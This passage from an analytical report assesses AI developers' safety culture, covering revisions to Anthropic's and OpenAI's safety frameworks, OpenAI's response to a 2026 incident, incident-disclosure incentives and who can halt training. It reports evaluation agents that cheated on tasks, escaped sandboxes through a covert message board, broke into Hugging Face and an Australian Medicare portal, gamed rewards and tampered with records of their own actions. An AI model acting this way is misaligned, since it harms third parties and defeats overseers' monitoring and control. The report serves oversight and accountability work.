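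Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, and what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI has to make a public admission when it adjusts its requirements, but it's less clear that it has to when the group simply finds safeguards sufficient because similar models are already available.

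Companies have since made pausing in general conditional on what their rivals do. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the pause would happen only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together on terms they could verify. No company promised to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end the pause.

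### Learning or erosion

These revisions can be read as companies learning. They wrote their first frameworks before anyone had put one into practice, and some of the rules turned out to be unworkable. A company that never changed its framework probably wouldn't be using it. Anthropic said in its announcement which of its earlier assumptions had failed, which is a sign of a proactive culture. An honest statement of what the company will do is also more useful to governments than a promise it would break.

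The less generous reading is that Anthropic weakened its commitments as they began to constrain it. Its exception covered an emergency in the 2023 version and any insufficiently careful rival from 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic had dropped the pledge. Axios similarly suggests that the industry's voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The pattern resembles normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from safety norms because no disaster has followed. One difference is that Anthropic publishes the new norm, so outsiders can at least see how much it has changed.

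Both readings can be true of the same revision. A company often discovers that a promise is unwise when it has to start paying for it, so a change made at that moment could reflect a lesson, a loss of nerve or some of each. Three tests can help to separate them:

- **Timing.** Erosion predicts that rules loosen as a model approaches the relevant threshold. Learning should follow new evidence, whenever it arrives.
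- **Published reasons.** A company that has learned something should be able to name what it found out since the last version, and its explanation should cover all the important changes.
- **Cost.** Early rules are likely to be wrong in both directions. If a company is learning, some revisions should make its work slower or more expensive.

### Two revisions compared

Version 3.0 does poorly on timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new version removed that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic had already introduced the ASL-3 security it required, but the company would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to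 acceptable levels. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether the company would have kept the promise.

The published reasons are much better. Anthropic discovered that its tests were ambiguous, and it describes the problem in detail. The argument from competition is less new, because Anthropic had already allowed for a reckless rival in the first version. The explanation also has gaps. GovAI's researchers found no reason in the policy for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks and of references to cyber operations. Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in its change log, but for version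 3.0 it only describes the policy as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement.

The revision mostly lightens the burden on Anthropic. Risk Reports take staff time and may be embarrassing, but a long pause in training could have made the company lose its position in the industry. Version 3.0 therefore looks like a mixture of learning and erosion, with more erosion than learning on the two tests that are harder to satisfy by writing well.

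Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, strengthened the policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose its outside reviewers in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives its safety reports. Now the Trust must approve the reviewers, and it can request an external review of any Risk Report. The timing counts in Anthropic's favor, because the company had said in February that its models did not yet require such a review. The change also places a burden on Anthropic, because reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and, in a public review, can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic will bear this burden only if the Trust uses its power, and the Trust may ask for a private review instead.

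The change log gives no reason for version 3.2. This suggests that published reasons are the weakest of the three tests, because a company has to explain why it loosens a rule but can tighten one with little explanation.

Later changes reduced some of what Anthropic had promised in February. The threshold for automated research determines when an outside review becomes mandatory and when the two promises to delay apply. Version 3.0 set it at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic explains both changes and admits that the threshold has been hard to define, but both resolve an ambiguity in a way that postpones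 its obligations. Version 3.4 also narrowed guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

On Hudson's stages, Anthropic's revisions look calculative, with numbered versions, a change log and a review of its own compliance. The company explains failed assumptions as a proactive organization would, but it usually responds by loosening its own requirements. It announced and explained dropping its pause commitment, but it removed the nuclear, radiological and cyber items without giving a reason, which is closer to how a pathological organization drops promises. However, GovAI's researchers suggest that Anthropic may have removed these items because it came to think the risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

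OpenAI's planned rewrite is reactive in its timing, because it follows an accident. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes "an incredible feeling of urgency", including about similar developments at other companies. The rule to compare across versions is the halt on development at the Critical level. This rule would be easy to satisfy if the new text defined adequate safeguards as whatever protected Astra. Requiring more than OpenAI had in September 2026 would strengthen the rule in a way that burdens the developer, which Anthropic's past revisions have mostly not done.

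## How the companies handle incidents

OpenAI is rewriting its framework because of an accident, and its behaviour around that accident is better evidence of its stage than either version of the framework. Incident handling is also the part of the ladder closest to its origin in Westrum's work on bad news. A company can't choose when an incident happens, as it can with the publication of a framework. During an incident, someone has to decide, on incomplete information, whether to stop work that colleagues want finished, and the decision usually leaves a dated record.

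Serious accidents also tend to have smaller precursors, so an investigator can see how staff responded to each one before anyone outside was watching. A warning looks much clearer once we know what followed, so it is fairer to ask what people knew on each date and how hard it would have been to find out more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Staff ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in sandboxes (computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet). The models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions so that staff could measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

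Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared software service into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied some private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a small part.

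### OpenAI's response, date by date

*OpenAI's handling of the incident in 2026, marked against the expected signs for incident handling. Original placements, based mostly on OpenAI's own account.*

| Date | What OpenAI did | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access; the leaders of the July response did not know about the board | Calculative at best |
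| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking evaluation and let it continue | Calculative |
| 5–7 July | Responders opened an incident, closed the routes they knew of and restarted the evaluations | Reactive |
| 17 July | Staff asked Hugging Face whether its break-in had affected OpenAI's data | Unclear |
| 19–20 July | Responders followed up a new alert, stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face | Calculative |
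| 21 July | The company announced that its models were responsible | Between calculative and proactive |
| Late July and August | It paused training and brought in outside investigators | Reactive in timing, proactive in breadth |
| 26 August | It published a report that included the warnings it had missed | Partly proactive |

The late May observation is the most useful for judging culture because no outsider had yet reported harm. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were leaving each other messages, and some had reached the internet. A proactive organization would have asked how this was possible and where else it was happening. OpenAI's case resembles Westrum's near miss over Iraq, in which people knew about a problem but did not report it to anyone who could act. The "calculative" rating is generous, since organizations at that stage at least log near misses.

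This information would have mattered later, because the research model that led the attack was in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. Anyone who knew that could have suspected that the model had learned to look for such channels and that closing one would not be enough.

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in the hacking evaluation, which were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. Their decision is easier to understand given that staff who test hacking ability expect to see hacking, and would finish few evaluations if they stopped at every suspicious scan. But these agents were attacking OpenAI's own shared systems instead of their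 assigned targets. They had gained administrator control of the service the day before, which responders apparently didn't discover until July.

The alert therefore reached people who understood much of what it meant, but they treated the explanation as a reason to stop investigating. This failure is typical of the calculative stage. It may also have been normalization of deviance if the staff had already seen many similar alerts pass without consequence.

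By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it on 5 July. OpenAI says this happened because misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That helps explain why a team's observation in May never reached the security leaders. It is a weaker explanation for the June alert, which OpenAI's on-call responders had investigated.

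A larger response came only after an outage. The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and responders then found the break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. The work was competent, but it closed only the routes that responders knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

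The clearest reactive step in the sequence is restarting within two days, before anyone had explained why the agents were behaving this way. The leaders didn't know enough to see the danger, although people elsewhere in the company did.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

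OpenAI was partly lucky to discover the incident itself. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on the company's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of the incident from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

Once responders understood the alert, they acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and blocked the evaluation the same day. They also contacted Hugging Face and found that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. The later shutdown was initially incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running and shut it down.

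### How OpenAI told the public

OpenAI's quick disclosure is only modest evidence of a proactive culture. The company announced its responsibility a day after finding the connection, when many companies would have waited for their lawyers. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so staying silent would have been risky.

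The tone of the announcement also drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) headlined it as a partnership with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation". The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the July alert, but didn't mention the earlier warnings. It may not have pieced them together yet.

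On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company promised a technical report but at first gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release details of the hack for others to study.

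OpenAI disclosed much of what happened itself. Staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and its report of 26 August covered the May observation, the June alert and the July restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* took its most damaging findings from this report, and a company at the pathological stage would be very unlikely to have volunteered them.

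OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day to summarize the findings, says they "should have". OpenAI admits a mistake only in the second wording. The report also describes the agents' misbehaviour as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, which is how reactive organizations tend to talk about accidents. The rest of the report is better than this phrase suggests, because it traces the behaviour to habits that training had rewarded and does not blame any individual.

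### Whether the repairs go beyond this case

Much of OpenAI's response addresses the whole class of problem, as a proactive company's would. The company now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also tightening isolation across its research systems and building a way to halt evaluations anywhere in the company. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the report came out.

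OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the break-in, even though they knew the alert was real. The new 30-minute rule, under which responders pause anything they can't show to be a false alarm, is therefore more important than the extra monitoring. The rule would have called for a pause in June if the alert had counted as severe enough.

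This is a calculative remedy, because it replaces judgement with a procedure. It helps less in a case like the one in May, when a team saw something strange. OpenAI plans an escalation process that will also cover problems that employees spot, with clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. Whether employees use it will depend partly on how managers treat the first few people who raise a false alarm.

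I would give OpenAI's response after 21 July less weight than its earlier decisions. By late August, the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Almost any company would be careful under those conditions. In June and early July, when staff were making routine decisions that no outsider could see, OpenAI's conduct was calculative at best, and its repair at the end was reactive.

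### The outside investigation and its limits

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, to study the incident. Three researchers spent six days at its offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but after the researchers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the material.

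The terms were nevertheless restrictive:

- **Dates.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. This left out the observation in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.
- **Questions.** The investigators answered seven agreed questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
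- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad terms of the engagement. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and gave feedback on the draft.
- **Access to the model.** The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

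Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the investigation was independent. One argued against calling the report independent because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse future access. This commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. Another objected to the small team and narrow questions. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return, and that a limited outside report was much better than a company's own account alone.

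The critics are right about the terms, but there is little sign that OpenAI shaped the findings. The investigators published embarrassing results, including agents' attempts to tamper with records of their own actions. They also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

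The scope of the investigation matters more than the redactions for placing OpenAI at a maturity stage. The investigators studied the agents' behavior, whereas an assessment of safety culture depends on what staff and managers did. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but OpenAI's handling of it wasn't one of the seven questions. OpenAI is the source of what outsiders know about the missed warnings. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and advise on procedures, but that does not replace a published outside account of why nobody stopped the evaluation in June.

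METR had asked for more. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Inviting outsiders while the company's inquiry was under way was a proactive step, though letting them examine the managers' decisions would have been a stronger one. OpenAI gave outside assessors longer-term access later in the year.

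### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been working in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

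*Two companies' handling of break-ins by their models in 2026.*

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| When the break-ins happened | 11–13 July | From April onwards |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Earlier warnings that staff saw | Late May, 27 June, 5 July | None reported |
| When the company stopped the evaluations | 20 July, a day after the alert | 23 July, the day it found suspicious records |
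| When it told the victims | 20 July, the day it found the link | 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

After learning of its incident, OpenAI told the victim and the public faster than Anthropic did. Anthropic looks better on how it discovered the break-ins. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed them, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Disclosing an incident nobody else knows about is stronger evidence of a proactive culture than confirming one already in the news.

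Anthropic describes its review as "proactive" but acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Learning from a competitor's accident is still better than waiting for one's own. A more serious problem is that Anthropic's earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and misjudged them, whereas Anthropic's staff were not watching closely enough to see any. In a follow-up published on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of evaluation records, after the fact.

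Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and listed several ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. A month later, it attributed them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic publicly replaced the more flattering explanation before an outside review had taken place, as one would hope a company would do if it kept investigating after finding a plausible cause.

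The follow-up contains better evidence of a proactive culture from before the incidents, when Anthropic twice set back its own work in response to weak signals. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. However, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from the automated system as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June, except that they knew the problem was real and thought it could wait.

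The company did not find every case itself. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. According to Axios, Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Three developers reported such break-ins in one summer, so the weakness was clearly not limited to OpenAI. Developers in general had treated hacking tests as safe because the test environments were supposed to be sealed.

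### OpenAI's 19 cases and the Medicare portal

OpenAI later published other misbehaviour by its agents. By 16 October 2026, it had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). We expect a calculative company to collect and publish cases, but including ones that outsiders would never have discovered is closer to proactive.

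Most of these cases happened in the same two months as the first warnings about the message board. The rule-breaking by agents that the team saw in late May was therefore part of a wider pattern. If staff had collected the cases at the time, they would have had a much stronger argument for stopping.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

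How this delay reflects on OpenAI's culture depends on when its staff found the breach. If they found it in a search of old records shortly before September, the main failure was in detection, as with Anthropic's three-month delay. If they knew in June or July and told nobody outside, the case would be much closer to the pathological stage. Either way, the contrast with Hugging Face reflects poorly on OpenAI. OpenAI told that company on the day it found the link, after the break-in had become public, and said on 28 July it would keep notifying the owners of other services its models had accessed. It notified Australia about three months after the breach, when that case was not yet in the news.

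### Why the more open company can look worse

These disclosures create a paradox. A company that searches harder for incidents and publishes more of what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. The first detects 80% of them and publishes them all. The second detects 20% and publishes a quarter of those:

100 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 80 published incidents

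100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 published incidents

The first company appears sixteen times worse, although both had the same number of incidents and the first is much better placed to prevent the next one.

A developer with no published cases may have had none, or it may never have searched for them. Anthropic's review is close to a real example of this problem. Before 23 July, neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of any of the three break-ins. The search then found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The models had not changed that week, and the break-ins came to light because someone checked.

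Outside studies have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information for the study. Companies that did not take part avoided this scrutiny.

The paradox applies mainly to minor incidents and near misses, which stay hidden unless the company looks for them. Victims of serious harm can often detect it without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did, so a serious incident counts against any company, however open it is. But Anthropic's case weakens this distinction, because at least two of the organizations its models broke into had not noticed.

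How each incident came to light is more informative than the number of incidents. A company that finds most of its own incidents within days, and before the victims do, is probably watching closely. OpenAI does badly on both points for the summer of 2026, since Hugging Face detected the worst incident first and most of the 19 cases were months old by October. Anthropic found its three incidents itself, but late. A healthy record should also contain many near misses for each serious case.

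Evidence collection for the July edition of the AI Safety Index ended before the Hugging Face attack, so its grades do not reflect the attack. If the reviewers of the next edition mostly count incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic will get lower grades partly because they published theirs, and a company deciding whether to search its own records for incidents will have a reason not to.

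## Who can stop a training run or a release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began building a way to halt evaluations anywhere in the company. It will help only if someone is allowed to use it when colleagues want to continue. The on-call staff who let the hacking evaluation continue on 27 June 2026 made a routine technical judgement, and a company's maturity stage depends partly on who can overrule such judgements.

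The authority to stop a training run or release is a better guide to a developer's maturity stage than the size of its safety team. Suppose one company employs 300 safety researchers who can only send their findings to the head of product. If the findings are worrying and a rival has just launched a better product, the head of product still decides whether to release, and hiring another 300 researchers wouldn't change that. A second company has 20 researchers and an officer who must approve every release. It does less safety work, but the officer can block a release if the results are bad.

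A safety team that can only advise is a sign of a reactive culture if managers listen to it mainly after accidents, and of a calculative culture if they listen to it before every release. At a proactive company, the team would have the authority to delay a training run or release.

A veto also has drawbacks. Other staff may stop worrying about safety because catching problems is someone else's job, and executives can give the veto to a person who rarely says no. In Hudson's generative organizations, a formal veto hardly matters because the people doing the work stop it themselves. But the AI companies' frameworks look mostly calculative, and at that stage a veto is probably worth its drawbacks.

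### Decision rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Decision rights in the two companies' own documents.*

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report and collect feedback on it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
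| Who can reject the safety advice | The same two people | OpenAI's leadership |
| What the board does | Hears of the decision afterwards; in one special case, must approve it | A committee oversees the decisions |
| Who changes the rules | The two executives propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | For the governance framework, the legal department oversees updates and presents material ones to the board committee |

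At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a Risk Report, so each appears to have a veto. But the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer is also a member of staff, and a chief executive usually has ways to persuade staff to agree.

According to Anthropic, the officer also proposes updates to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it gets enough resources, and checks major contracts against it. This makes one person clearly accountable, but that person approves releases under a policy they help write and interpret. As a check, staff can report breaches to at least one executive outside the officer's reporting line, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

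For an ordinary release, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision only after the executives have made it. GovAI describes an exception in which both bodies must approve an argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The executives approve the report that makes this argument, so they have some influence over whether the two bodies vote.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic chose the Trust's first trustees and the serving trustees choose their successors, but they have to consult the company on certain key matters. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reports that the Trust will over time select most of the board. An Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the Trust could not remove the chief executive "or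 any other employee of Anthropic". Its main power is therefore indirect, since it picks directors, who could replace the chief executive. This could change who runs Anthropic, but it would be a very slow way to stop a training run that looks dangerous.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, testing the model further or strengthening its safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject that advice. The July 2026 panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute recommended first that OpenAI remove this power.

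There is a reasonable case for letting leaders keep the override. Someone has to weigh the group's advice against everything else and answer for the result, and a group of company leaders is not very independent of leadership anyway. The override also does harm only when leaders use it badly, and there seems to be no public record of whether they have ever used it. But if they have never needed it, they would lose little by giving it up.

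The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check on paper. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee then, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. However, the power to delay launches would have been little use in the summer of 2026, because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. The committee also oversees decisions about safeguards during development, but it is less clear that it can order a training run to stop.

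OpenAI's governance framework now also gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for the purposes of EU rules. The framework's section on responsibility doesn't establish whether they could refuse a European release that the head office wanted.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is harder to work out who could stop a release at the other three American developers. The Future of Life Institute's panel found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of executive leadership. The panel advised the company to set out who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. Google DeepMind may well have a committee that could block a release, but if outsiders don't know which committee it is, they can't ask why it let a release go ahead.

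The panel advised Meta to establish ways of auditing its framework. Without them, an outsider has little reason to believe that managers follow whatever procedure they have for holding back a model. At xAI, a safety officer would have little basis for a veto, because there would be no rule to invoke when a model breached a threshold.

These gaps are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The paper did not credit OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI with such a role, and the median score was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules and are independent of the managers they check.

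The researchers argue that such roles in other high-risk industries help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that their absence will matter more as competition intensifies. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and noted that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. That wording allows a manager to continue development after only brief consideration of a pause.

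OpenAI has a head of safety, so a low score doesn't prove that nobody does the job. Anthropic's score of 75% doesn't show whether its safety officer has ever refused anything. Anthropic's written decision rights are at the upper end of the calculative stage, because the safety officer has to agree to a release. OpenAI's are also calculative, because its safety group has a fixed place in the process but leaders can reject its advice. xAI's fall short of the calculative stage. There is too little on the public record to place Google DeepMind or Meta confidently.

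### Staff numbers, computing power and dissolved teams

A team with authority still needs enough people to find problems. The available staffing figures are poor. The EA Crux Project's percentages are rough estimates, and Olson says her comparison is also based on a rough estimate of company staffing. She concludes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful.

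All such figures depend heavily on who counts. Take an imaginary company of 5,000 people, with 60 who study how to control advanced models, 190 who build filters against misuse and 250 who protect its systems from intruders:

60 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2%

(60 + 190 + 250) ÷ 5,000 = 10%

Both answers are defensible. The narrow count is more relevant to the most severe future risks, but the Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of ordinary security, which the narrow count leaves out.

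Computing power may be a better measure than headcount of how much priority a developer gives safety, because safety researchers need it for experiments and every other team wants it too. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024).

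Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejects the explanation that the team had become obsolete, partly because both leaders could have moved to similarly well-paid work on making models more capable. He adds that a company that saw its own work as an existential threat ten months earlier shouldn't disband the team working on that threat, however much it had learned since. This is a good argument against the decision, but his larger conclusion, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, now looks too strong given what the company sacrificed over Astra two years later. The episode does show that a pledge of resources means little if nobody has the authority to collect them. One of Superalignment's leaders was OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, yet by Leike's account even the team's leaders could not get enough computing power.

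OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team in July, splitting responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity among senior staff in existing teams. The company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost a job. After Constantin covered the report, a spokesperson denied the breakup and said OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

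The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether there is still a team. That matters less for authority than whether one person can see all the results and take a combined case to the advisory group. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a complete view. According to OpenAI, Jain does, though presumably alongside a head of safety's other duties. OpenAI's governance framework in May listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, but the spokesperson didn't mention that post when replying in August.

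OpenAI has given much the same reason for breaking up Superalignment and for rearranging preparedness work, which is that the work continues inside other teams. A generative organization would handle safety this way, but the explanation is also convenient for OpenAI. The June alert is some evidence that OpenAI is not such an organization, because the staff running and watching the evaluation did not stop it themselves.

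### Pauses that became public

OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 is the clearest public case of a developer holding back its own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that summer's measures as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, calls it one of the first times any AI developer had publicly slowed its work for security reasons. OpenAI's framework was by then more than two and a half years old.

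The case shows that OpenAI can stop, but it gives much less evidence about who can force it to. Both articles describe the pause as a decision by the company. The advisory group may have demanded it over the objections of product managers, or the leadership, with the Hugging Face attack still recent, may have wanted it from the start. Only the first explanation would be evidence that a safety body has real authority.

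The pause also ended in a compromise. OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities to a limited group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Most decisions about risky models probably end in similar compromises. A safety team that can't block a release might still get the dangerous part removed, and a count of blocked releases would miss that influence.

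In other public cases, such as the launch OpenAI shelved in October 2026 and Anthropic's interruptions to its own training that spring, it also isn't clear from outside who first asked for the decision or whether anyone resisted. These decisions caused delays, and Anthropic's researchers seem to have stopped on their own initiative, which would be a better sign than a veto.

Outsiders see a handful of stopped training runs or releases a year, though AI companies make decisions about both constantly. They can't calculate what share of all stops this is, because the companies choose which ones to announce. The power to veto can also have an effect without being used, when a product manager expects a refusal and doesn't ask for approval.

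Publishing how often leaders accepted safety advice would help only a little. If an advisory group makes 40 recommendations in a year and leaders accept 38, the acceptance rate is 95%, even if the two they rejected were the only ones that would have delayed a major release. A more useful record would list each request for a delay, the delay's expected length and the outcome. Anthropic has promised something in this direction. When it starts using certain powerful models internally between Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The company writes that explanation itself, but readers can at least compare it with what happened later.

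### Whether unused authority counts

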